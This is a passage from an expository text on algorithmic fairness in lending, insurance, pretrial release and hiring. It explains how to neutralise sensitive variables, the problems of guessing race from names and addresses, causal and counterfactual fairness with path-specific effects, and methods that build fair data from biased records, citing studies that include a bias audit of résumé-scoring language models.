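In a linear model, the bank can neutralise group by entering the average of the group variable, s, for everyone. This does not carry over to other models. If the average is 0.45, a decision tree that separates the groups at s = 0.5 would treat every applicant as a member of group B. In a logistic regression, suppose an applicant's risk would be 50% in group B and 10% in group A, and the groups are the same size. Entering s = 0.5 gives 25%, not the 30% average of the two risks, because the model averages the log-odds.

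The discrimination-free insurance price from the last section avoids this problem because it averages the group-specific predictions themselves. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* takes a related approach, "train then mask", which hides the sensitive variable after training.

One complication of averaging, which the loan example concealed, is that the predictions may no longer add up to the actual total. Suppose that well-educated members of group B default at a rate of 40% instead of 20%, so that education reduces defaults more in group A than in group B. The 1,000 borrowers then have 355 defaults. Weighting the groups by their population shares, 55% for group B and 45% for group A, gives averaged estimates of 45.5% for low education and 26.5% for high education, which imply 379 defaults. An insurer with the same mismatch would collect too much and would have to cut its prices by about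 6% to match its claims. Grabowicz and colleagues instead choose the weights that give the smallest error on the recorded data, which would raise group A's weight in this example from 45% to 68%.

The model must also predict outcomes for combinations of characteristics that hardly exist. To average over colour in the wine data, the forest would have to rate a red wine with the acidity and sugar of a white one. The data contain few such wines, so the prediction depends on the form of the model. An insurer has the same problem with any characteristic that nearly determines a customer's group.

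### Pretrial release in New York

Yang and Dobbie tried this kind of correction on real court records in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*. They first surveyed eight tools that American police forces, courts and parole boards use to predict risk. All eight leave out race and use criminal history or past crime, but they differ on education and employment. Virginia's sentencing commission had found that race was highly predictive of reoffending, but left it out and accepted some loss of accuracy because it thought race was "standing in" for things like economic deprivation and poor schools.

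Yang and Dobbie knew of no tool in use that included race during fitting and then neutralised it. Pennsylvania's proposed risk scale came close, because its development included the first step of the formal-equality estimate. The state's sentencing commission reported in 2016 that the scale left out race and county, but that the analysts had controlled for both when working out how much weight to give the other factors.

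Their own test concerned New York City, where courts arraigned 249,776 criminal cases in 2016, 82% of them for misdemeanours. Judges released about 70% of defendants on a promise to return and set bail for most of the rest. The average arraignment lasted about six minutes. Under state law at the time, the only purpose of bail was to ensure that defendants returned to court, so the outcome to predict was a missed court date.

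Yang and Dobbie found that nearly all commonly used algorithms included variables correlated with race, which produced substantial proxy effects against Black defendants. Both corrections from the last section, fitting with race and fitting to white defendants only, substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with those algorithms.

This is better evidence than the wine ratings that the correction matters in practice, because the proxy effects were already in the data. But it describes what algorithms would have recommended, not what judges would have done with the recommendations. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have returned to court, so any such comparison depends on predictions for people unlike those judges released. The corrections also do not repair an outcome that biased policing has distorted, as Yang and Dobbie acknowledge. Rearrest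 would be such an outcome if police arrested Black residents more readily for the same conduct. A missed court date is probably a safer choice, since the court itself records it.

### When nobody has recorded race

Every method in this section needs the sensitive variable for past cases, and lenders often do not have it. US rules require mortgage lenders to collect applicants' race but generally forbid collecting it for other kinds of credit. Many companies also choose not to ask customers for sensitive data, as *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) notes. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could require firms to collect and disclose such data.

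Regulators and companies commonly guess race instead. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of people who share the person's surname and updates it using that of the person's neighbourhood. A later version adds first names. US regulators relied on such guesses in car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and Colorado's draft rules for insurers also provide for them.

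Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested what happens when a regression uses guessed race. They matched each of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who report their race when they register, to the average car-insurance premium for that voter's zip code, age and sex. The version of the guess that used first names labelled 379,681 voters as Black, of whom 74% had reported being Black and 22% white. It also mislabelled as white about a third of the voters who had reported being Black.

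With reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. Mislabelling alone would shrink this difference to $1.71, because each label would cover a mixture of groups. The people labelled Black include many white voters, so their average premium would be only $2.08 above that of voters who reported being white. The people labelled white include many Black voters and others with higher premiums, so their average would be $0.37 above the same baseline.

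Yet when Xin and colleagues regressed the actual premiums on guessed race, the difference grew to $3.42. The guessing method uses neighbourhood, so its errors tend to give people the race of those who live around them. Premiums also vary by neighbourhood, so White voters in mostly Black areas may be counted as Black and raise the average premium for that group. After controls for age, sex and zip-code income, poverty and unemployment, the difference for Black voters was still $2.27 with guessed race and $1.74 with reported race. For Hispanic voters, the uncontrolled difference was slightly smaller with guessed race, $3.32 instead of $3.55, so an auditor cannot assume that guessed race always overstates the difference.

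The premiums in this study are local averages for a standard driver, not the voters' own bills. Because price depends so heavily on place in these data, they may exaggerate the problem. But redlining is also based on place, so fair-lending data are likely to have some of the same structure.

Using guessed race would weaken the corrections as well as the audits. In the loan example, the coefficient on education was −0.35 without group and −0.30 with it. If the bank guessed group with purely random errors, the coefficient would fall between these values, and education would still act partly as a proxy for group. If the errors were correlated with neighbourhood, the coefficient could be wrong in either direction.

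Better guesses of people's sensitive attributes would help audits. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* points out that assigning each person the single most accurate label can bias an audit substantially. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) proposes an estimator that uses probabilities of race. It is unbiased if those probabilities are correct on average in a specified sense (mean consistency). Verifying that condition requires knowing the true race of at least a sample of people.

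Other proposals limit who sees the data. Zhang and colleagues' insurance-pricing method works with privatised records of the sensitive characteristic. Xin and colleagues point to trusted third parties, which could hold the data and run the tests without disclosing anyone's race to the insurer. Such a third party could give a bank everything it needs for the formal-equality estimate, but it would have to take part in every new decision for the substantive-equality estimate or a corrected black-box score.

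## What changes when the arrows are read as causes?

The corrections described so far do not depend on what causes people to default. Johnson and colleagues represent an applicant having a different race by changing one entry in the records. But an applicant born into another group might have gone to a different school and grown up in a different neighbourhood, so other entries might differ too. To work out what the bank would have predicted for that person, an analyst needs a theory of how group membership affects the other entries.

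### Equations, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model is a theory of this kind. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, take their definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has an equation for each recorded variable, which computes it from its direct causes and from background factors that nobody has recorded. Suppose that scores on a university entrance test follow the equation

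score = 60 + 10s + u

where s is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and u stands for everything else that affects the score. The equation works in one direction only. Changing someone's group would change their score, but changing their score, for instance through a marking error, would not change their group.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. Pearl writes do(score = 70) for an intervention that gives everyone a score of 70. This does not change who belongs to which group. Conditioning on a score of 70 instead selects the people who earned that score, who are more likely than others to belong to group A.

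A counterfactual question is about what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose that an applicant from group B scored 65, and we want to know what they would have scored in group A. The answer takes three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the background factors from the records. Since 65 = 60 + u, this applicant's u is 5.
2. Action: set s to 1.
3. Prediction: compute the score again with the same u, which gives 60 + 10 + 5 = 75.

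If the records do not determine u exactly, the first step gives a probability distribution instead of a number. The accuracy of the answer depends on the equation, and Kusner and colleagues warn that data generally cannot be used to refute such equations, even with experiments on every variable.

### The Berkeley admissions case

A dispute about graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s is the standard example of why it matters which path an effect takes. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) reports that the university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments, and women sometimes did slightly better than men. Women had applied more often than men to departments with many applicants for each place.

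In Pearl's graph of the case, sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department. Whether the nine-point gap is discrimination depends on how we judge the path through department choice. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines a *resolving variable* as one that the sensitive variable influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows *unresolved discrimination* if we can follow the arrows forward from the sensitive variable to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable.

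If department choice is resolving, only the direct arrow from sex to admission could be unresolved discrimination. The figures within departments suggest that this effect was small or slightly in women's favour, as long as no unrecorded factor affected both where people applied and whether they got in. If schools had steered girls away from mathematics, someone might refuse to call department choice resolving, and the same figures would then be evidence of discrimination.

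Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptical viewpoint, because it objects to every path that a resolving variable does not justify. They also describe a benevolent viewpoint, which accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. By a proxy they mean a variable that the sensitive one affects and that ought not to influence the prediction, such as a person's name. Both viewpoints match the classes of Johnson and colleagues fairly well:

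| Class | Path | Sceptical viewpoint | Benevolent viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate (x) | s → x → Y | Open, because x is resolving | Open, because x is not a proxy |
| Suspect (w) | s → w → Y | Closed, because w is not resolving | Closed, because w is a proxy |
| Sensitive (s) | s → Y | Closed | Formally open |

The last entry matters little in practice, because the paper's benevolent version doesn't use s as an input to its predictions. A more important difference is that a sceptic treats an unclassified variable as suspect, while someone with the benevolent viewpoint treats it as legitimate.

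The viewpoints can also conflict when everyone agrees on the labels. Suppose race affects where a family lives, the neighbourhood determines the school, and education affects repayment. If education is legitimate and address is suspect, the path race → address → education → default contains one of each. The path is acceptable under the sceptical definition because it passes through education, but not under the benevolent definition because it passes through address.

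### Removing the influence of a proxy

Of the kinds of proxy discrimination that Tschantz surveyed, Kilbertus and colleagues define a causal one. A prediction Ŷ shows no proxy discrimination based on a person's name if, for any two names n and n′,

P(Ŷ | do(name = n)) = P(Ŷ | do(name = n′))

Deleting the name achieves this only if the name does not affect any other input. Suppose that employers reject applicants with certain names, and that people with those names have two years less work experience on average as a result. A hiring model that doesn't use names would still give these people lower scores for inexperience. To cancel the effect, the model has to use the name and add the two years back.

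The analyst must subtract only what the name causes, not everything it predicts. People with those names may also have less experience because of their race, in ways that don't involve their names. A regression of experience on name alone would mix the two effects. Removing unresolved discrimination is difficult for a similar reason. Kilbertus and colleagues show that a model without access to the sensitive variable cannot in general remove the unresolved influence without also removing influence that passes through a resolving variable. The bank in the earlier sections needed to know each applicant's group for much the same reason.

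### Effects along particular paths

Causal models also allow an analyst to measure how much of a difference travels along each path. Let M be a mediator, meaning a variable on the way from s to Y, such as department choice. Write Y(1) for the outcome a person would have if s were 1, and Y(1, M(0)) for the outcome if s were 1 but M had the value it would have taken with s at 0. The standard definitions are:

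- Total effect: E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]
- Natural direct effect: E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]
- Natural indirect effect: E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In the Berkeley admissions example, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain the natural direct effect by imagining that applicants choose their own departments and only the sex reported on the form changes. For the controlled direct effect, everyone applies to the same department. If mathematics favoured men and history favoured women, the controlled direct effect would differ between the two departments.

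A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when a change in s travels along one chosen path and everything off that path stays as it was. In a linear model, it is the product of the coefficients along the path.

The example from the last section, with education (x) and address (w), shows what this adds. Read its regressions as causal equations. Belonging to group A raises the chance of high education by 40 percentage points and, among equally educated people, the chance of living in North by 20 points. High education raises the chance of living in North by 50 points. The risk of default is 20 points lower with high education, 10 points lower in North, and 5 points lower for group A. Four paths then contribute to group B's higher average risk:

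- s → Y contributes 5 points.
- s → x → Y contributes 0.4 × 20 = 8 points.
- s → w → Y contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 points.
- s → x → w → Y contributes 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 points.

These add up to 17 points, the gap in the full model. Each of the other estimates closes some of the paths:

| Treatment of the variables | s → Y | s → x → Y | s → w → Y | s → x → w → Y | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
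| Full model | Open | Open | Open | Open | 17 |
| Education and address legitimate | Closed | Open | Open | Open | 12 |
| Address suspect, adjusted for group and education | Closed | Open | Closed | Open | 10 |
| Address suspect, adjusted for group alone | Closed | Open | Closed | Closed | 8 |
| Education and address suspect | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | 0 |

The two corrections for a suspect address differ only in how they treat the path from group to education to address to default. Calling address suspect does not settle whether that path should be open. A bank might object to using address because landlords in North turn away members of group B, yet accept that educated people earn more and can afford to live there. The bank can express this view by labeling the paths, but not by labeling only the variable.

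Judging each path takes more work than judging each variable because there are many more paths. If every pair of variables is linked, each additional mediator doubles the number of paths, so ten mediators give 1,024. Kilbertus and colleagues agree that judging each path is more comprehensive, but they find it "tedious in practice" and think resolving variables and proxies cover most relevant cases.

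### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues define fairness for individuals instead of averages. A prediction is counterfactually fair if, for a person with recorded characteristics x and sensitive characteristic s, and for any other possible value s′,

P(Ŷ(s) = y | x, s) = P(Ŷ(s′) = y | x, s)

for every y. Here Ŷ(s′) is the prediction the person would have received with s′ instead of s. Both sides are conditional on the same x and s, because both describe the same person. The counterfactual version keeps the person's background factors, but variables that s affects may change.

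Requiring only that group averages be equal would be weaker. Kusner and colleagues point out that a model could discriminate strongly against half of the people and strongly in favour of the other half, and the average effect would still be zero.

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that the sensitive variable does not affect, directly or indirectly. These may include background factors that an analyst has inferred. If using one of these variables seems objectionable, Kusner and colleagues suggest adding it to the sensitive variables. For example, an applicant's race does not affect their mother's race, but a bank that treats the applicant's race as sensitive should treat the mother's race as sensitive too.

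Their example of a car insurer shows that fairness can require using race. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other people and have no more accidents. If the insurer uses only the colour of the car, it overcharges members of that race. A linear regression on race and colour adjusts for the group's preference for red cars and recovers how aggressive a driver is likely to be. This full model charged group B more for the same education in the loan example, but it is counterfactually fair here because race does not affect accidents by any route.

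In its basic form, counterfactual fairness closes every path from s to the prediction, so it treats everything s affects as suspect. The formal-equality estimate fails this test if group affects education, because an applicant might have had a different education, and therefore a different estimate, if they had belonged to the other group. A bank that considers education legitimate would need a path-specific version of the definition, which Kusner and colleagues mention as a variation.

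### Predicting grades at law school

Kusner and colleagues tried their definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted students' first-year average grade from race, sex, undergraduate grades and the score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They assumed that race and sex influence undergraduate grades and LSAT scores, so they could not use the grades or the scores directly.

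One of their solutions, Fair Add, assumes that each score is the sum of two parts, one that depends on race and sex and a remainder specific to the individual. They regressed undergraduate grades and LSAT scores on race and sex, subtracted the predicted values, and used the remainders to predict law school grades.

Johnson and colleagues take the same step for the substantive-equality estimate, β_w(w − w̄ₛ). Both methods keep only the remainder of a suspect variable, which is the difference between its value and the value that the sensitive variables predict. Johnson and colleagues take the coefficient from a regression that includes s, while Kusner and colleagues fit a new regression on the remainders alone. With linear regression the coefficients are the same, because the remainders are uncorrelated with s, so leaving s out does not change the coefficients. Kusner and colleagues say they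 used logistic regression, which is puzzling because a grade is not a yes-or-no outcome. They call the work of Johnson and colleagues perhaps the closest to their own, with similar arguments "from a non-causal perspective."

Their other solution, Fair K, assumes that a student's unrecorded knowledge affects the undergraduate grades, the LSAT and the law school grades, and that knowledge is independent of race and sex. They inferred each student's knowledge from the records and used it to predict the grade. They compared both solutions with a full model and with an "unaware" one that leaves out race and sex:

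| Predictor | Inputs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Race, sex, undergraduate grades, LSAT | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Undergraduate grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Remainders of undergraduate grades and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors' errors are only 5% to 6% larger than the full model's. As with the loan data, these errors measure how well each method reproduces recorded outcomes. Here the outcomes are grades, and Kusner and colleagues think that race and sex bias those too.

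They also checked whether the full and unaware models were counterfactually fair. Assuming the model with unrecorded knowledge was true, they simulated students with their actual race or sex and again with a different one. Both models' predictions shifted when race changed, though the unaware model's shifted less. The predictions hardly changed with sex, because sex had little effect on undergraduate grades or the LSAT in the fitted equations. These results depend on the assumed equations being correct, which the test cannot establish.

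Fair Add and the substantive-equality estimate may use the same arithmetic, but the causal reading involves a stronger claim about it. In the test-score example, the applicant from group B who scored 65 has u = 5, while an applicant from group A with the same score has u = −5. A prediction that uses only u treats these two applicants differently, but each would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to the other group, because their score would have changed and u would not. A supplement to *Counterfactual Fairness* makes the general point that group can have an effect when people with equal scores are compared, even if the prediction is counterfactually fair. The causal reading therefore offers an answer to the complaint that the substantive-equality estimate treats equally qualified people differently.

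The answer works only if the person would have kept the same remainder in the other group. If bad schools hold back the most able students more than others, the gap between the groups is not constant, and subtracting it does not recover anyone's u. The loan example cannot satisfy the assumption, because education there has only two values. A poorly educated member of group B is 0.18 below that group's average. The corresponding level in group A would be 0.67 − 0.18 = 0.49, which is neither high education nor low.

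### When a permitted effect depends on the sensitive variable

So far, closing one path has left the others as they were. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, prove that this is possible only under a strict condition. They want a prediction that does not respond directly to a protected variable s and that responds to a permitted variable x exactly as the real outcome does. Such a prediction exists if and only if s and x do not interact:

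∂²E[Y | s, x, z] / ∂s ∂x = 0

where z stands for the other direct causes of Y. In words, the effect of x on the average outcome must be the same at every value of s.

A prediction that ignores s must respond to x in the same way whatever the value of s. If the real effect of x depends on s, the prediction must get that effect wrong for someone. When x and s do not interact, the average outcome is the sum of one part that involves x and another that involves s, so the analyst can hold s fixed in its own part without changing the part that involves x.

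Edström and colleagues state the theorem for continuous variables such as age, but the same reasoning applies to the loans. Suppose that high education lowers the risk of default by 30 points in group A and by 10 points in group B. An estimate that ignores group can put the reduction at 30 points, 10 points or something in between, but it can't be right for both groups. Someone has to decide which error to accept, because the fair data model does not determine this.

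The condition is hard to meet. Even a logistic regression with no interaction term usually violates it, because its effects are additive in log-odds, not in probability. If education divides the odds of default by four, it lowers the risk from 50% to 20% in one group and from 20% to about 6% in another. The effect is 30 percentage points in the first group and 14 in the second.

In simulations that support the theorem, Edström and colleagues trained neural networks to predict an outcome that was either a sum or a product of one barred variable and two permitted ones, plus noise. They used one penalty for responding to the barred variable and another for distorting the effects of the permitted variables. When the outcome was a sum, stronger penalties reduced the response to the barred variable and brought the permitted effects closer to their true values. When it was a product, stronger penalties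 reduced the response to the barred variable but did not make the permitted effects more accurate.

They also tried replacing the barred variable with its average, as in the formal-equality estimate. This preserved the permitted effects very well when the outcome was a sum but badly when it was a product. The average was zero in their simulations, so the product was zero for everyone and the method discarded all the legitimate information. A lender whose data had strong interactions between variables could not rely on this correction, though few real data sets would be as extreme.

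### Separating the paths in résumé screening

Researchers can also use path-specific effects to examine a system that someone else has built. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) used them to test language models that score résumés. They divided the effect of gender or race on the score into direct and indirect effects. They then split the indirect effect into a job-relevant part, which passes through education and work experience, and a redlining part, which passes through name and address.

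Earlier tests of such models often inserted a name or a gender into an otherwise fixed résumé. Doing so breaks the real connections between gender, education and experience, so these tests cannot show how much of a gap passes through qualifications. Yu and colleagues instead generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations to resemble the American workforce. They took gender, race, age, state and education from census survey data on workers aged 18 to 44, and estimated years of experience from a long-running household survey. They chose first names from Social Security records by gender and age, and surnames from census figures by race. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé.

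The study tested four models on text résumés and four on résumé images, with and without a photograph. Each model scored how well the applicant suited the job, from 0 to 100. Five occupations, three formats, two sensitive characteristics and four models per format gave 120 cases. An effect counted as present if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé does not state gender or race and has no photograph | 49 of 80 |
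| Direct and indirect effects in opposite directions, with no clear total effect | 6 of 120 |
| Job-relevant effect only | 6 of 120 |
| Redlining effect only | 6 of 120 |
| Both job-relevant and redlining effects | 53 of 120 |

The six cases with opposing effects are a good reason to look at paths, because an auditor who compared only the total effect of gender or race would have found nothing in them. The 53 cases with both kinds of indirect effect also show that a gap was seldom due only to qualifications or only to proxies.

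The most striking figure, 49 of 80, is harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred gender or race from the rest of the résumé and used it. But if a model learns an applicant's gender from their first name, the effect passes through the name and belongs to the redlining path. A text model can learn gender only from the text it is given, so holding every relevant detail of the résumé fixed should leave no direct effect. Yu and colleagues merged variables with many values into broader categories before estimating the effects, so some information from the names probably ended up in the "direct" effect. These cases are still evidence that deleting gender and race does not remove their influence, but the division between direct and redlining effects is less certain than it appears in the table.

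Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. This increase is easier to explain because a photograph can reveal gender or race and is neither a qualification nor one of the listed proxies.

The counts do not measure the size of the effects, and with about 12,000 résumés per occupation even a small effect can be statistically significant. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are also older than those employers can use now. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true bias of these models, so they could not check whether their method recovers it. They suggest testing the method on models built with a known bias along one path. They also accept that other people might divide the variables differently. For example, someone who blames unequal schools for differences in education would not count everything that passes through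 education as job-relevant.

### Can race or sex be a cause?

All of these definitions depend on what would happen if someone's race or sex were different, and some critics doubt that this question makes sense. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin held that there is "no causation without manipulation." On this view, a drug can be a cause because an experimenter can give it to one patient and withhold it from another, whereas nobody can assign people a race.

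Pearl and others reply that whether we can change something in practice doesn't affect whether it is a cause. For example, the moon causes the tides even though nobody can move it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have a different objection, which this reply does not answer. A causal graph assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. In the Berkeley graph, this means that the link between sex and department choice could change without changing sex itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. If nobody expected women to study different subjects, do different work or behave differently from men, being a woman would not mean what it means now. Similarly, a chess piece that moved differently would not be a bishop, because moving diagonally is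 part of what makes a piece a bishop rather than an effect of being one.

They think this matters for fairness because the social meaning of sex makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. Treating people differently because of an isolated bodily trait, such as the shape of their earlobes, would merely be irrational or mean. They propose diagrams that show what constitutes a social group instead of what the group causes. People could then debate which ways of acting on the group's social meaning are wrong.

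Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) report in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that Kohler-Hausmann had already argued that the counterfactual model is the wrong way to detect discrimination in both law and social science. They add that it is unclear which alternative to imagine. Suppose Nora, a Latina applicant, is refused a loan, and we ask whether she would have got it if she had not been Latina. We could imagine her with the same income and address, or with different parents and a different childhood. The answer may be yes in one case and no in the other, and we cannot tell from the question which version is closer to the real Nora.

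They apply this criticism to the law-school predictor, which they describe as changing a person's race while everything else stays the same. That description is not quite accurate, because Kusner and colleagues let the LSAT score and undergraduate grades change with race and keep only the background factors fixed. But a weaker form of the criticism still applies, because someone has to decide what counts as a background factor. Fair K assumes that a student would have had the same knowledge if they had been of another race, which is a strange assumption if race affects which schools people attend.

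Kasirzadeh and Smart want analysts who use counterfactuals to state which conception of race they are using and which features of the person they hold fixed. They do not reject every use of counterfactuals.

### What can be said without changing anyone's race

One reply is to change how people perceive race rather than race itself. Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many smaller interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. For example, an experimenter can change the race an employer perceives by randomising the names on job applications.

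This is a good reply for a direct effect such as s → Y. Whether a loan officer treats an applicant differently on seeing a different name is a clear question that an experiment can answer. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the usual interpretation of such experiments, but they don't dispute that names can be changed. The reply is much weaker for a path such as s → w → Y. Changing the name on an application form does not change where the applicant went to school, and the law-school predictor depends on an estimate of how race affected grades and test scores over many years.

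Kilbertus and colleagues note that interventions on race or gender are hard even to conceptualise, especially for an individual. Their definition of proxy discrimination avoids some of this difficulty because it requires intervening only on proxies, such as names, visual features or the languages a person speaks at home, though the analyst still has to know how the proxy affects the other variables. The definition also covers less, because it counts the influence of race on education as discrimination only if that influence passes through a listed proxy. Unresolved discrimination concerns every path that begins at the sensitive variable, so the difficulty of intervening on race or gender applies to it in full.

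*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse (2024)* still uses counterfactuals but proposes different criteria from the interventional ones used by Kusner and colleagues. Its tests on the same law-school data indicate that the choice of criteria can affect which models an analyst would use.

Johnson and colleagues' purely predictive reading avoids the dispute. Following Holland, they acknowledge that race and gender are not neutral concepts and use the categories as others have recorded them. A bank can compute the substantive-equality estimate without deciding what race is or what the applicant's life would have been like in another group.

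But then the bank cannot tell applicants that they would have received the same estimate as members of the other group. It still needs a causal judgment to label education suspect, but making that judgment does not require imagining any particular applicant with a different race. Historical evidence that universities turned away members of group B may be enough, and it is easier to obtain than the equations for how an applicant's life would have gone in the other group.

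## How else can fair data be constructed from unfair data?

The corrections described so far change a model's predictions but not the bank's records. Several researchers instead replace the records, or the distribution behind them, with a fair version and train an ordinary model on that. The new data are meant to differ from what actually happened, so each method needs a rule for what to change and what to keep.

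### The closest fair world

Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, start with a causal graph and decide which paths from the sensitive variable to the outcome are unacceptable. They then look for a "fair world", a distribution p* in which the effect along those paths is zero or nearly zero, and which is otherwise as close as possible to the observed distribution p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

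D(p ‖ p*) = Σ p(v) · log [p(v) / p*(v)]

where the sum runs over all combinations v of the variables. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as p* makes the observed records less probable. In practice, the analyst fits the model by maximum likelihood as usual, but considers only parameters that keep the unwanted effect within chosen limits.

They tried this on records from Broward County, Florida, to predict which defendants would reoffend within two years. They allowed race to affect the prediction through prior convictions but not directly. In the unconstrained model, the direct effect of changing a defendant from white to Black was to multiply the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Holding that ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy only from 67.8% to 66.4%. Dropping race from the model instead lowered it to 64.0%.

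The loss of accuracy was larger in the Adult income data. Closing the direct path from sex to income and the paths through marital status lowered accuracy from 82% to 72%. Without this constraint, the effect along these paths was an odds ratio of 3.16. About three quarters of the people in the data have low incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would have been more accurate than the constrained model.

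Staying close to the observed data can be a drawback. Nabi and Shpitser note that in a linear regression, setting the direct effect to zero is the same as dropping the sensitive variable. In the loan example, this gives the race-blind estimates, in which education partly stands in for group. The closest world without a direct effect therefore has redlining in Johnson and colleagues' sense. The formal-equality estimate avoids this but fits the records slightly less well.

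### New applicants come from the unfair world

A model of the fair world describes people whose education, income and other attributes follow p*, but the people who apply for loans tomorrow will follow p. Nabi and Shpitser criticise an earlier method by Zhang, Wu and Wu because it repaired the training data but did not change new cases, so its guarantee did not cover them.

Their own solution is to use only those facts about an applicant whose distribution is the same in both worlds, such as age. For everything else, they average the prediction over the values that such a person might have in the fair world:

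E*[Y | z₂] = Σ E*[Y | z₁, z₂] · p*(z₁ | z₂)

Here z₂ stands for the facts that the two worlds share, and the sum runs over the possible values of the remaining variables, z₁.

This can discard a lot of information. If the bank in the loan example averaged over education, it would give everyone in group B an estimate of 41.1% and everyone in group A 24.2%, whatever their own education. The bank could skip the averaging in this simple case because the linear constraint leaves the distribution of education unchanged. In the Adult test, the constrained model predicted income from sex, age and nationality alone, while the unconstrained one also used education, occupation and working hours. The loss of these variables probably explains much of the ten-point loss.

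Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, avoid the averaging by combining past cases and new applicants in one data set. They treat the applicants' outcomes as missing and fit the constrained model to everyone at once. They also let the fit change the weight each person's background characteristics carry in the population, which gives it more ways to satisfy the constraint. In a simulation with 5,000 people and a direct effect of 2.19, the mean squared error was 1.00 without any constraint, 3.50 with the original method and 1.17 with the new weights.

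The improvement has two limitations. The bank has to refit the model whenever somebody applies, and one applicant's estimate can depend on who else is applying. The simulation also measures the direct effect only in the reweighted population, where it is nearly zero. Real applicants come in different proportions, so some of the effect could remain among them.

These constraints also apply only to the average effect, so the correction can fall unevenly on individuals. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, derive the most accurate prediction that satisfies such a constraint. For squared error it is

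fair prediction = ψ(z) − Θ · D(z) / σ²

where ψ(z) is the best unrestricted prediction, Θ is the unwanted effect, D(z) measures how strongly the prediction for people like z influences that effect, and σ² is the average of D(z)². When every effect of the sensitive variable is unwanted, D is largest for people whose group is rare among those with the same background.

In one of Nabi and Benkeser's examples, the outcome averages 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.75s, and x is spread evenly between −2 and 2. The share of people with s = 1 rises from 12% at the lowest x to 88% at the highest. By the formula, the prediction for someone with s = 1 falls by 0.15 at x = 2, where such people are common, and by 1.12 at x = −2, where they are rare. People with s = 1 still lead by 0.22 in the middle of the range but trail by 0.52 at both ends, and the average difference is zero. Nabi and Benkeser warn that the correction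 will burden some people more than others, and suggest that constraints within each type of background may suit some applications better.

### Keeping each person's rank

Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, change each person's record to what it might have been if they had belonged to a chosen baseline group. In their example, sex affects education, and both affect salary. If a woman has more education than 60% of women, they give her the level that exceeds the education of 60% of men. They then find her salary's rank among women with her actual education, and give her the salary with the same rank among men with her new education. They adjust variables in causal order, ending with the outcome. They leave resolving variables unchanged, meaning those through which the analyst accepts the influence of sex.

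The outcome has to change too. Otherwise the records of who repaid would still contain the effect of sex, and a model could recover that effect from a resolving variable that doesn't influence repayment.

The method assumes that people would have had the same rank in the other group, which no data can confirm. Unlike subtracting group averages, preserving ranks allows the gap between groups to vary, so it can account for schools that hold back their most able pupils the most. Plečko and Meinshausen also prove that, if there are no resolving variables, predictions from the adapted data have the same distribution in every group, even if the assumption about ranks is false. This result requires the causal graph to be right, with no hidden common causes.

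New applicants are easier to handle here, because the bank can translate their records in the same way, provided it knows their group.

Variables with few values are a problem for the method because people with the same value cannot be ranked against each other. To match group A's education in the loan example, the method would have to move 59% of the poorly educated members of group B to high education. These people would be chosen at random, so two identical applicants could get different estimates.

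The choice of baseline also affects the overall default rate. The adapted loan data contain about 200 defaults per 1,000 borrowers with group A as the baseline and about 445 with group B. The real number was 335, so a bank that used either version to set interest rates would need to rescale the estimates.

### Repairing the database

Salimi and colleagues, who divide variables into admissible and inadmissible ones, approach the problem as database researchers. They require the outcome to be independent of the inadmissible variables given the admissible ones:

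P(Y | admissible, inadmissible) = P(Y | admissible)

This is the fairness assumption of the fair data model, applied only to recorded variables. The method inserts and deletes as few records as possible to satisfy it. New applicants need no translation, because the model uses their admissible characteristics as recorded.

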